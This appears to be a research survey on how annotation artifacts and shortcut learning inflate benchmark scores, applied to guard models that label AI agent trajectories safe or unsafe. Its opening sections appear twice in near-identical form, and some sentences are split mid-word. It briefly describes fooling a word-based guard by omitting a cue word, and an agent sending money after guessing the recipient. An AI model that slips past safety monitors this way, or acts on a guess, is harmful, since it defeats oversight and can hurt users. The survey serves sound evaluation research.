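# Annotation artifacts and domain-generalization failures in language and vision research as precedents for AI agent safety evaluation

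## How can an AI agent's safety score be high for the wrong reason?

Researchers compare machine-learning systems by running them on a benchmark, a fixed set of examples with recorded correct answers. A high score should mean that the system can do the task, but researchers in language processing and computer vision have repeatedly found high-scoring systems that could not. These systems had learned accidental patterns created by the way people collected or wrote the examples, and their scores fell when the test examples came from somewhere else. The same failure could happen in safety testing of AI agents, a younger field in which language models now write much of the data. This section defines the terms needed to explain how.

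### Agents, trajectories and guards

An agent is a language model that acts through tools (email, a command shell, a browser, a payment system) over several steps. Its trajectory is the full record of one run: the requests, the tool calls, what the tools returned, and the replies. Safety researchers want the whole record because the last reply can look fine after a bad run. *AgentDoG* (2026), a paper from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, has a small example. A user asks an agent to send 200 yuan to a contact named Zhang Wei. The contact search returns three people of that name: a coworker, a classmate and a gym trainer. The agent guesses that the user means the coworker, sends the money and reports success. The final message would alarm nobody; the fault is in the step where the agent guessed. The paper's definition fits such cases. If each step $t_i$ of a trajectory consists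 of an action and the observation that follows it, then

$$y = \text{unsafe} \iff \exists i : \text{Unsafe}(t_i)$$

so one bad step makes the whole record unsafe. A record in which the agent meets an attack and refuses to go along with it counts as safe.

A guard model reads a prompt, a proposed action or a trajectory and labels it safe or unsafe. According to *StepGuard* (2026), early guards rated single prompts or replies. Newer ones rate an agent's plan before it starts or each tool call before it runs. Long trajectories are harder to label. *DRAFT* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence of risk in a trajectory as sparse and buried in noise, while the guard learns from a single safe-or-unsafe label for the whole trajectory. Under those conditions, the guard may reduce its training error faster by learning a simple pattern anywhere in the text than by learning to recognize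 the real evidence.

"Agent safety evaluation" can mean two tests. One gives a guard finished records and counts how many it labels correctly. The other gives an agent tasks, some of them harmful or booby-trapped, and counts how often it misbehaves. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) state that *ATBench*, their benchmark of 1,000 trajectories, tests guards and does not measure how often deployed agents act unsafely. Both kinds of score can mislead, because a stray word can change a guard's label or make an agent refuse.

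Real harmful runs are expensive, sensitive or dangerous to collect in bulk, so many developers use a scenario generator to write scenarios or whole trajectories by the thousand. A scenario generator is a language model together with its prompts, a taxonomy of risks, a list of tools and some filters.

### What the scores measure

Take "unsafe" as the class to detect. Recall is the share of unsafe items that the guard flags, and precision is the share of flagged items that really are unsafe. F1 combines the two:

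$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

This formula leaves out safe items that the guard correctly lets through. Balanced accuracy includes them by averaging the share of unsafe items flagged and the share of safe items passed. AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) applies to guards that give a score instead of a verdict. It is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting half, so random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

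Some metrics can give a high score to a system that cannot tell safe steps from unsafe ones. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) tests a constant policy that labels every step "unsafe" on a set of 731 agent steps, of which 525 were unsafe. The policy has perfect recall and a precision of 525/731, which gives an F1 of .836. Its balanced accuracy is .500, the same as a coin flip.

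Working guards can come close to this. *AgentDoG* tests Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, on 250 safe and 250 unsafe trajectories. Its F1 was 66.3%, but the reported rates imply that it caught 248 of the unsafe trajectories and also flagged every safe one. On the same test, LlamaGuard3-8B, a specialised guard, caught only 17 unsafe trajectories but raised no false alarms, for an F1 of 12.7%. Balanced accuracy reverses their ranking, at 49.6% for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and 53.3% for LlamaGuard3-8B, and shows that both are close to useless.

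### Artifacts, shortcuts and an invented example

A better metric will expose a constant policy. It will not expose a guard that discriminates well by means of the wrong evidence.

The term "annotation artifact" comes from *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018), which studied sentences that crowd workers had written to order. The workers' habits made the labels predictable, often to a model that saw only half of each example. An annotation artifact is a pattern that comes from how a dataset was made and predicts the label, but isn't what the task is about. Gururangan and colleagues stress that artifacts do not make any particular example incorrect. The problem is how often a feature appears with each label, so a reviewer who checks examples one at a time can approve every one and miss the pattern. Human reviewers checked all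 1,000 trajectories in ATBench, for example, and corrected five of the safe/unsafe verdicts. That is good evidence that the labels are right, but almost no evidence about artifacts.

A shortcut is a decision rule that uses such a regularity and fails where the regularity is absent. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give the example of a small network they trained to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but dropped to random guessing when the shapes could appear anywhere. At least three rules fit the training pictures: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). Testing the network on pictures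 with the same layout and sizes cannot reveal which rule it has learned.

Here is an invented example of the same problem with agents. A scenario generator writes 100 harmful and 100 harmless scenarios. It tends to make harmful requests sound hurried, so the word "urgent" appears in 90 of the harmful scenarios and 10 of the harmless ones. The developers shuffle the 200 scenarios, train a guard on half and test it on the rest. This is a same-source split, because both halves come from the same generator. If the guard has learned only the rule "urgent means unsafe", it scores about 90%. Then someone tests it on 100 harmful and 100 harmless scenarios by other authors, who use "urgent" in 20% of both kinds. The rule now catches only 20 of the harmful scenarios and wrongly flags 20 of the harmless ones.

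| Rule and test data | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Urgent means unsafe", same generator | 90% | .90 | .90 | .90 | .90 |
| "Urgent means unsafe", other authors | 50% | .50 | .20 | .29 | .50 |
| Always "unsafe", either test | 50% | .50 | 1.00 | .67 | .50 |

The classes are equal in size, so accuracy and balanced accuracy are the same. Every metric in the first row looks good, but the rule is useless on the new scenarios, where its F1 score is lower than that of a guard that flags everything.

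Published agent data can show a similar pattern. On one set of agent steps, Demirkiran and Ernstberger built a rule that uses only the tool's name and predicts that tool's most common label. Its F1 was .901 when training and test steps came from the same task areas and .495 when the test steps came from an area left out of training. They caution that a guard could score well by using a cue that predicts the labels, but that finding out whether a particular guard does so takes an experiment on that guard.

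### Two faults that look alike

The drop from 90% to 50% has two causes, which discussions of benchmarks often conflate. One is a cue that predicts the label within a dataset. The other is a difference between that dataset and the setting where people will use the system.

To state the second one exactly, it helps to have the notion of a domain, a group of examples with a common origin. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets, attach to every input $x$ and label $y$ a domain $d$, such as the hospital that made a tissue slide or the camera that photographed an animal. Each domain has its own distribution $P_d$, and a training set is a mixture of them:

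$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d$$

where $q_d^{\text{train}}$ is the share of domain $d$. A same-source split draws the test set from the same domains as the training set. A held-out domain is one with a training share of zero that supplies the test examples, and a leave-one-domain-out test holds out each domain in turn. For agent data, a domain might be a dataset, a suite of tools or a scenario generator.

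Either fault can occur alone. Suppose 90% of real requests containing "urgent" were also harmful and 90% of those without it were harmless. The guard would keep its 90% accuracy in use, but it would still be detecting a word rather than harm, and an attacker could beat it by leaving that word out. Now suppose instead that no word in the generated requests gives away the label, but the requests cover only email and calendars, and a company puts the guard in front of an agent with a command shell. The guard may have learned to recognize harm in email. It can still allow a command that wipes a disk, because it was never trained on one. Searching the dataset for words that give away the label would not reveal this gap.

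A change of domain does not always lower performance. Koh and colleagues looked at several datasets in which it caused no appreciable drop, and left them out of their benchmark for that reason. When a guard's score does drop, the guard is not always at fault, because two datasets may use different definitions of "unsafe". Wang and colleagues warn that their own guard may do worse where the risk types are new or where annotators follow a different labelling policy.

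The two faults can also combine, which is probably why people confuse them. Geirhos and colleagues describe a model that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The model had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan. Some hospitals had far more pneumonia than others, so the model could guess reasonably well from the hospital alone. A difference between domains had become a cue within the pooled training data. Someone who pools mostly harmful scenarios from one generator with mostly harmless ones from another creates the same problem, because the guard can learn to recognise the generator's style. Adding sources helps only if each one supplies both labels in similar proportions.

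### One generator on both sides

When one generator writes both the training and the test data, the score shows neither fault. The generator links "urgent" to harm equally strongly in both sets, so an agent that relies on the word still scores well. The test also covers only one domain, so it cannot show whether the agent would fail in another. More data from the same generator does not help, since a test set of 20,000 scenarios would only estimate the same 90% more precisely. A deliberate search for cues could still find the word "urgent", but it could not reveal what the generator never writes about.

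*AgentDoG*, from the Shanghai laboratory, is a real and fairly careful example. It generated more than 100,000 training trajectories, then used the same pipeline for the 500-trajectory first release of ATBench. The test drew on a library of 2,292 tools, none of which appeared in training, so a guard could not succeed by memorising tool names. But the training and test data still share the pipeline's other patterns, including any that come from deciding whether a record will be safe or unsafe before writing it. The paper's smallest guard scored 92.8% on this test, while OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.2 scored 90.0%.

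Comparing the guard with the untrained version of the same small model gives a rough idea of how much of its accuracy is real skill. Training raised accuracy by 31.2 points on the pipeline's own test, and by 23.4 and 19.5 points on R-Judge and ASSE-Safety, two benchmarks from other groups. A guard that had learned only the generator's quirks would not have gained about 20 points on other groups' benchmarks. The larger gain on the pipeline's own test could come from such quirks or from a test that suits the training, and these results are not enough to tell which.

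Li and colleagues then released the larger ATBench, on which the same guard scored 64.0% and GPT-5.2 scored 69.0%. The new records are more than twice as long, many introduce a risk early that takes effect only several turns later, and most of the models compared did worse on them, so I would not conclude from this result alone that the guard's earlier score was high for the wrong reason. Still, the guard went from leading by 2.8 points to trailing by 5 on data from the same laboratory.

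## How can an AI agent's safety score be high for the wrong reason?

Researchers compare machine-learning systems by running them on a benchmark, a fixed set of examples whose right answers have already been recorded. In language processing and computer vision, they have repeatedly found high-scoring systems that could not do the task the benchmark was meant to test. These systems had learned accidental patterns left by the way people collected or wrote the examples, and their scores fell when the test examples came from a different source. The same failure could happen in safety testing of AI agents, a younger field in which language models now write much of the data.

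### Agents, trajectories and guards

An agent is a language model that acts through tools (email, a command shell, a browser, a payment system) over several steps. Its trajectory is the full record of one run: the requests, the tool calls, what the tools returned, and the replies. Safety researchers want the whole record because the last reply can look fine after a bad run. *AgentDoG* (2026), a paper from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, has a small example. A user asks an agent to send 200 yuan to a contact named Zhang Wei. The contact search returns three people of that name: a coworker, a classmate and a gym trainer. The agent guesses that the user means the coworker, sends the money and reports success. The final message would alarm nobody; the fault is in the step where the agent guessed. The paper's definition fits such cases. If each step $t_i$ of a trajectory consists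 of an action and the observation that follows it, then

$$y = \text{unsafe} \iff \exists i : \text{Unsafe}(t_i)$$

so one bad step makes the whole record unsafe. A record in which the agent meets an attack and refuses to go along with it counts as safe.

A guard model reads a prompt, a proposed action or a trajectory and labels it safe or unsafe. *StepGuard* (2026) recounts that early guards rated single prompts or replies. Newer ones rate an agent's plan before it starts or each tool call before it runs. Long trajectories are harder to label. In *DRAFT*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe the evidence of risk in a trajectory as sparse and buried in noise, while the guard learns from a single safe-or-unsafe label for the entire trajectory. The guard may then reduce its training error faster by learning a simple pattern in the text that correlates with the label than by learning to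 recognize the real evidence.

"Agent safety evaluation" can mean two tests. One gives a guard records of finished agent runs and counts how many it labels correctly. The other gives an agent tasks, some of them harmful or booby-trapped, and counts how often it misbehaves. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,000 trajectories, states that it tests guards and does not measure how often deployed agents act unsafely. Both kinds of score can mislead, because a stray word can change a guard's label or make an agent refuse.

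Real harmful runs are expensive, sensitive or dangerous to collect in bulk, so many developers use a scenario generator to write thousands of scenarios or whole trajectories. The generator consists of a language model, its prompts, a taxonomy of risks, a list of tools and some filters.

### What the scores measure

Take "unsafe" as the class to detect. Recall is the share of unsafe items that the guard flags, and precision is the share of flagged items that really are unsafe. F1 combines the two:

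$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

This formula leaves out safe items that the guard correctly lets through. Balanced accuracy counts them, because it averages the share of unsafe items flagged and the share of safe items passed. For guards that give a score instead of a verdict, AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe item scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Ties count half, so random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

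Some metrics can give a high score to a constant policy, which gives the same answer to every item. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, tried the policy "always unsafe" on 731 agent steps, of which 525 were unsafe. Its recall is perfect and its precision is 525/731, which gives an F1 of .836, but its balanced accuracy is .500, the same as a coin flip.

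A model can get a higher F1 score than a specialised guard by labelling almost everything unsafe. *AgentDoG* tests Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, on 250 safe and 250 unsafe trajectories and reports an F1 of 66.3%. The reported rates imply that the model flagged 248 of the unsafe trajectories and all 250 safe ones. LlamaGuard3-8B, a specialised guard, caught only 17 unsafe trajectories but raised no false alarms, for an F1 of 12.7%. Balanced accuracy reverses their order, at 49.6% for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and 53.3% for LlamaGuard3-8B, and both scores are close to the 50% expected from guessing.

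### Artifacts, shortcuts and an invented example

A better metric will expose a constant policy. It will not expose a guard that discriminates well by means of the wrong evidence.

The term "annotation artifact" comes from Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. They studied sentences that crowd workers had written to order, and found that the workers' habits often let a model predict the answer from only half of each example. An annotation artifact is a pattern left in a dataset by the way it was made, which predicts the label but isn't what the task is about. The fault is in how often a feature appears with each label, and Gururangan and colleagues stress that artifacts do not make any particular example incorrect. Li and colleagues had human reviewers check their whole benchmark, and the reviewers corrected five of the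 safe/unsafe verdicts. That is good evidence that the labels are right but almost no evidence about artifacts, because someone who checks records one at a time can approve them all without seeing the pattern.

A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a regularity in the data and fails where that regularity is absent. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than random guessing when position no longer indicated the answer. At least three rules fit the training pictures: going by shape, going by position, or counting white pixels (the moons were smaller).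 All three would also work on any test with the same layout and sizes, so no such test can show which one a network has learned.

The same thing can happen with agents, as in this invented example. A scenario generator writes 100 harmful and 100 harmless scenarios. It tends to make harmful requests sound hurried, so the word "urgent" appears in 90 of the harmful scenarios and 10 of the harmless ones. The developers shuffle the 200 scenarios, train a guard on half and test it on the rest. This is a same-source split, because both halves come from the same generator. If the guard has learned only the rule "urgent means unsafe", it scores about 90%. It is then tested on 100 harmful and 100 harmless scenarios by other authors, who use "urgent" in 20% of each kind. The rule now catches 20 harmful scenarios and wrongly flags 20 harmless ones.

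| Rule and test data | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Urgent means unsafe", same generator | 90% | .90 | .90 | .90 | .90 |
| "Urgent means unsafe", other authors | 50% | .50 | .20 | .29 | .50 |
| Always "unsafe", either test | 50% | .50 | 1.00 | .67 | .50 |

The classes are equal in size, so accuracy equals balanced accuracy. Every metric in the first row looks good, but the rule is useless on the new scenarios, and its F1 there is lower than that of a guard that flags everything.

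Published agent data can behave in a similar way. On one set of agent steps, Demirkiran and Ernstberger built a rule that uses only the name of the tool and predicts that tool's most common label. Its F1 was .901 when training and test steps came from the same task areas, and .495 when the test steps came from an area left out of training. They caution that a cue that predicts the labels shows only that a guard *could* score well by using it. Finding out whether a particular guard does use it takes an experiment on that guard.

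### Two faults that look alike

The drop from 90% to 50% has two causes, which are easy to confuse. A cue predicts the label inside the dataset, and the dataset differs from the setting where people will use the system.

To state the difference exactly, it helps to have the notion of a domain, a group of examples with a common origin. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets, attach to every input $x$ and label $y$ a domain $d$, such as the hospital that supplied a tissue slide or the camera that photographed an animal. Each domain has its own distribution $P_d$, and a training set is a mixture of them:

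$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d$$

where $q_d^{\text{train}}$ is the share of domain $d$. A same-source split draws the test set from the same domains as the training set. A held-out domain supplies test examples but has a training share of zero, and a leave-one-domain-out test holds out each domain in turn. For agent data, a domain might be a dataset, a suite of tools or a scenario generator.

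Either fault can occur alone. Suppose that in real life, too, 90% of the requests containing "urgent" were harmful and 90% of those without it were harmless. The guard would still be 90% accurate in use, but it would be detecting the word rather than the harm, and an attacker could beat it by leaving the word out. Now suppose instead that the generator's wording contains no such cues, but it writes only about email and calendars, and a company puts the guard in front of an agent with a command shell. The guard may have learned to recognize harm in email and still allow a command that wipes a disk, because it was never trained on one. Searching the dataset for suspicious words would not reveal this problem.

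A change of domain does not always reduce performance. Koh and colleagues left several datasets out of their benchmark because the change caused no appreciable drop. A drop also does not always mean that the guard has failed, because two datasets may define "unsafe" differently. Wang and colleagues warn that their own guard may do worse where the risk types are new or where annotators follow a different labelling policy.

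The two faults can also combine, which is probably why people confuse them. Geirhos and colleagues describe a model that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The model had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan. Since pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, the model could guess reasonably well from the hospital alone. A difference between domains had become a cue within the pooled training data. The same can happen when a guard is trained on mostly harmful scenarios from one generator and mostly harmless ones from another, because the guard can learn to recognise each generator's style.

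### One generator on both sides

When one generator writes both the training and the test data, neither fault lowers the score. The link between "urgent" and harm is equally strong in both sets, so a rule that exploits it still works on the test set. Both sets also cover a single domain, so there is no other domain to compare results with. More data from the same generator does not help, because a test set of 20,000 scenarios would only give a more precise estimate of the same 90%. A deliberate search for cues could still find the word "urgent", but it could not reveal which situations are missing from the generator's output.

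The Shanghai laboratory's *AgentDoG* is a real and fairly careful example. It generated more than 100,000 training trajectories with the same pipeline that produced the 500-trajectory first release of ATBench. The test drew on a library of 2,292 tools, none of which appeared in training. This stops a guard from succeeding by memorising tool names, but the training and test records still share the pipeline's other patterns, including any that come from deciding whether a record will be safe or unsafe before writing it. The paper's smallest guard scored 92.8% on this test, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 90.0%.

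Comparing the small model with the same model before safety training gives a rough idea of how much of that was real skill. Training raised its accuracy by 31.2 points on the pipeline's own test, and by 23.4 and 19.5 points on R-Judge and ASSE-Safety, two benchmarks from other groups. A guard that had learned only its generator's quirks is unlikely to have gained that much on the other benchmarks, unless they share the quirks. The extra gain on the pipeline's own test could come from such quirks or from a test that suits the training, and we can't tell which from these results.

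On the larger ATBench that Li and colleagues released later, the same guard scored 64.0% and GPT-5.2 scored 69.0%. The drop in the guard's score does not by itself show that it had relied on a shortcut, because the new records are more than twice as long on average, some contain a risk that takes effect only several turns later, and most of the models compared did worse on them. Even so, the guard went from leading by 2.8 points to trailing by 5 on data from the same laboratory.

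Li and colleagues themselves raise the worry about generation artifacts. To test it, they trained a small model on 2,000 new trajectories from their generator and evaluated it on R-Judge, where its accuracy rose from 81.0% to 87.6%. Testing on an outside source is the right kind of check, but it is unclear how different R-Judge is from the training data. Li and colleagues describe it as real agent records, whereas Wang and colleagues describe it as text synthesised by a language model and labelled by people. If the second description is right, the experiment shows transfer between two sets of model-written data, which is a weaker result than transfer to real records.

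Researchers in three other areas encountered these problems earlier. In natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, they found cues that revealed the label. In computer vision, they found that image datasets contain traces of their origin that a model can use instead of the object in the picture. In domain generalization, they built benchmarks that compared ordinary training, on equal terms, with methods designed to keep working when the data comes from a new source.

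## What did models that saw only half of each example reveal about language datasets?

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies that another, the hypothesis, is true (entailment), implies that it is false (contradiction), or does neither (neutral). A model that never reads the premise should do little better than always guessing the most common label. In 2018 several groups trained such models on the most popular NLI datasets, and the models did far better than that because of how people had written the hypotheses.

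### Sentences written to order

Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, introduced the Stanford corpus, SNLI, which has about 570,000 sentence pairs. The premises are captions that other people had written for photographs. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online tasks, saw a caption but not the photograph. They wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The instructions gave examples for the caption "Two dogs are running through a field":

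| Label | Example hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Entailment | There are animals outdoors. |
| Neutral | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. |
| Contradiction | The pets are sitting on a couch. |

About 2,500 workers contributed. For roughly a tenth of the pairs, four more workers each chose a label without seeing the original label, and at least three of the five labels agreed in 98% of cases. A second dataset, MultiNLI (MNLI), was built in nearly the same way. For *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) took premises from ten genres, such as fiction, government reports and telephone calls, and 387 workers wrote hypotheses for them. The training data and the "matched" test set cover the same five genres, and the "mismatched" test set covers the other five.

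The procedure is quick and gives equal numbers of each label. But each worker knew the label before writing the sentence, so any habit a worker had for making sentences false appeared only in the contradictions. A scenario generator that labels a scenario harmful before writing it follows the same order.

### The label without the premise

Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. They used fastText, which treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and two-word phrases. This hypothesis-only baseline is the best-known partial-input baseline, meaning a model that gets too little of each example to do the task.

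| Test set | Always the commonest label | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| MultiNLI, matched | 35.4% | 53.9% |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 35.2% | 52.3% |

To find the words responsible, they computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word $w$ and each label $c$ in the training data:

$$\text{PMI}(w, c) = \log \frac{p(w, c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$$

The fraction compares how often the word and the label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. The PMI of an unrelated pair is zero. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) discovered the same problem independently and reported in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* that 88% of the occurrences of "sleeping" in SNLI were in contradictions. Each label covers about a third of the data, so the PMI is $\log(0.88/0.33)$, or about 0.97 with natural logarithms. The maximum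 is $\log 3$, about 1.10, for a word that occurs with only one label.

Rare words reach that maximum easily by chance, so Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to every count first. A word that occurs five times, always in contradictions, then drops from 1.10 to about 0.03, and only words with a lot of evidence behind them stay near the top. The words that remained suggest how the workers went about the job:

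- **Entailment:** general words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", and vague numbers such as "at least". A worker can make a true sentence by replacing "guitar" with "instrument".
- **Neutral:** "tall", "sad", "favorite", "because". These add a detail or a motive that the premise leaves open.
- **Contradiction:** "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing", along with "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity, and "cat", probably because so many of the photos showed dogs.

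Some of these patterns may come from the instructions given to the workers. Gururangan and colleagues think the example about dogs primed them. It contains both "animals" and "outdoors", and its neutral sentence adds a purpose, "to catch a stick".

Length was also a cue in SNLI, where the median neutral hypothesis had nine tokens (words or punctuation marks), while 60% of entailed hypotheses had seven or fewer. Some workers seem to have made entailed sentences by deleting words from the premise. 8.8% of entailed hypotheses used only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. No single cue covers much of the data, and even the most predictive words are fairly rare. The classifier reached 67% accuracy by combining many weak cues.

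Gururangan and colleagues then asked how much this had helped models that read both sentences. They called a test example "easy" if the hypothesis-only classifier labelled it correctly and "hard" if not, and scored three strong models of the time on each group.

| Model | SNLI, all | SNLI, easy | SNLI, hard | MultiNLI matched, all | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% | 72.0% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
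| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% | 74.1% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

They concluded that the models relied heavily on artifacts. The gap of 20 points or more is good evidence that the headline scores were too high, but it doesn't show that the reliance was heavy. The hard examples still contain cues, but the cues fastText had learned point to the wrong label. A model that copied fastText's answers would score 0% on these examples. DIIN scored 72.7%, so it must have been using the premise much of the time. Some of the examples may also be difficult for reasons unrelated to artifacts.

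### Ten datasets, made in three ways

Poliak and colleagues ran a hypothesis-only neural network on ten NLI datasets and grouped the datasets by how they were made. In "elicited" datasets, people wrote a hypothesis for a given label. In "judged" datasets, the pairs came from existing text or from software, and people only chose the label. "Recast" datasets were converted automatically from datasets for other language tasks.

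| Dataset | How it was made | Pairs | Commonest label | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | elicited | 550,000 | 34.3% | 69.0% |
| MultiNLI (matched, development data) | elicited | 425,000 | 35.5% | 55.5% |
| JOCI | judged | 30,000 | 57.3% | 62.6% |
| SciTail | judged | 25,000 | 60.0% | 66.6% |
| SICK | judged | 10,000 | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| MPE | judged | 10,000 | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| Add-one RTE | judged | 5,000 | 85.3% | 85.3% |
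| SPR | recast | 150,000 | 65.4% | 86.6% |
| FN+ | recast | 150,000 | 57.5% | 61.1% |
| DPR | recast | 3,400 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The hypothesis-only model did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten datasets. Its biggest gain, 35 points, was on SNLI, which fits the explanation about workers' habits. But it gained about as much on SPR, a recast dataset, as on MultiNLI (21 and 20 points), and Poliak and colleagues saw no general trend by method of construction. Dataset size is also a confounding factor, because the four datasets on which the model gained nothing are the four smallest, with 10,000 pairs or fewer. A neural network may need more examples than that to learn the cues, so these four results are weak evidence that judging or recasting produces cleaner data.

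SPR and FN+ are informative because no worker wrote their hypotheses to fit a label. SPR's hypotheses describe properties of the participants in an event, such as "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient". Anyone can use knowledge of the world to guess whether these are true without reading a premise. That knowledge is sound, but SPR is still a poor test of inference, since the hypothesis-only model beat the best published result for a full model (80.6%).

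The automatic procedure used to create FN+ left a trace of the label in the text, just as the workers had. FN+'s makers replaced one word of a sentence with another and labelled the new sentence by whether it kept the original meaning. Bad replacements often made the sentence ungrammatical, as in "That is the way the system creations". Poliak and colleagues found that of the 50 hypotheses they checked that their model had correctly classified as entailed, 88% were grammatical, compared with 20% of the 50 it had correctly classified as not entailed.

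### A high score shows that a shortcut exists

A hypothesis-only model has to rely on patterns in the hypothesis, but a full model also sees the premise and might use it to answer properly. A high hypothesis-only score therefore shows only that a full model *could* use the shortcut, as with the tool-name rule for agent steps. The next step is to test the full model.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether RoBERTa, a language model they had trained on SNLI, relied on the hypothesis alone. It scored 91% with both sentences and 70% with only the hypothesis. They picked examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had got right, kept the hypothesis, and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. A model that used only the hypothesis would keep its old answer. In one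 example, the hypothesis is "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." The original premise puts the girl in a lush green field, and the new one puts her in the Sahara, which changes the label from contradiction to entailment.

RoBERTa gave the correct new label for 73% of the 300 edited SNLI examples. Accuracy ranged from 90% for contradictions edited into entailments to 42% for neutral pairs edited into entailments, though each type of edit had only 50 examples.

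Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, used a test that needs no rewriting of examples. They took examples that a model had called entailment or contradiction and replaced the premise with one from another example chosen at random. The two sentences were then unrelated, so the model's answer should have changed to neutral. Models trained on RTE, an older and smaller NLI dataset, changed their answers at least 97% of the time, while those trained on MultiNLI did so between 47% and 82% of the time. Models trained on three reading-comprehension datasets almost always changed their answers, even though partial-input baselines did very well on those datasets too. The strength of a shortcut in the data was therefore a poor predictor of how much a model trained on full inputs relied on it.

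The two papers report similar numbers but draw opposite conclusions. The same size of RoBERTa changed its answer for 73% of the swapped MultiNLI premises. Srikanth and Rudinger take their 73% as evidence that models do use the premise, while Elazar and colleagues take theirs as evidence that models often don't. The datasets and tests differ, so the match may not mean much, but both results fit a model that usually uses the premise and sometimes follows a cue in the hypothesis instead.

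*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) applies the same kind of test to models that judge where an agent's run went wrong. It moves one cue in the record of the run and leaves the error in place, so any change in the model's answer must come from the cue.

### A low score does not clear the dataset

A hypothesis-only baseline can detect only cues that sit in the hypothesis. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built a dataset to make the point. They put one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis, according to this scheme:

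| Code word in premise | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every row and every column contains all three labels, so one code word alone gives no information about the label, but the pair determines it. A model that sees both sentences can therefore score 100% by memorising nine combinations, while a premise-only or hypothesis-only baseline gains nothing from the code words.

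Real datasets have milder versions of this problem. On SNLI, a hypothesis-only version of the language model BERT scored 70.1%. When Feng and colleagues also gave it the last noun of the premise, it scored 74.6%, so it solved 15% of the examples that had counted as hard. In one of these, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the noun was "camera". The model answered "contradiction", apparently because people in the training captions smile at cameras. It did not infer this answer from the premise, though the answer could be called a reasonable guess about the world.

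McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, found a much larger problem of this kind. They suspected that models were using three rules that compare the two sentences superficially:

| Rule | Premise | Hypothesis that the rule wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any hypothesis made of words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
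| Accept any unbroken run of words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Accept any complete clause or phrase of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

The rules work well on MultiNLI, whose training data has 2,158 examples that support the first rule and only 261 that contradict it. McCoy and colleagues therefore built a test set called HANS, with 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates, in which each rule gives the right answer half the time. They trained four models on MultiNLI, including BERT, which scored 84% on the ordinary MultiNLI test. All four models were nearly perfect on the HANS pairs where the rules gave the right answer, but they mostly scored below 10% on the rest, where random guessing would score 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs that simply swap subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer"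 and "The lawyer saw the doctor".

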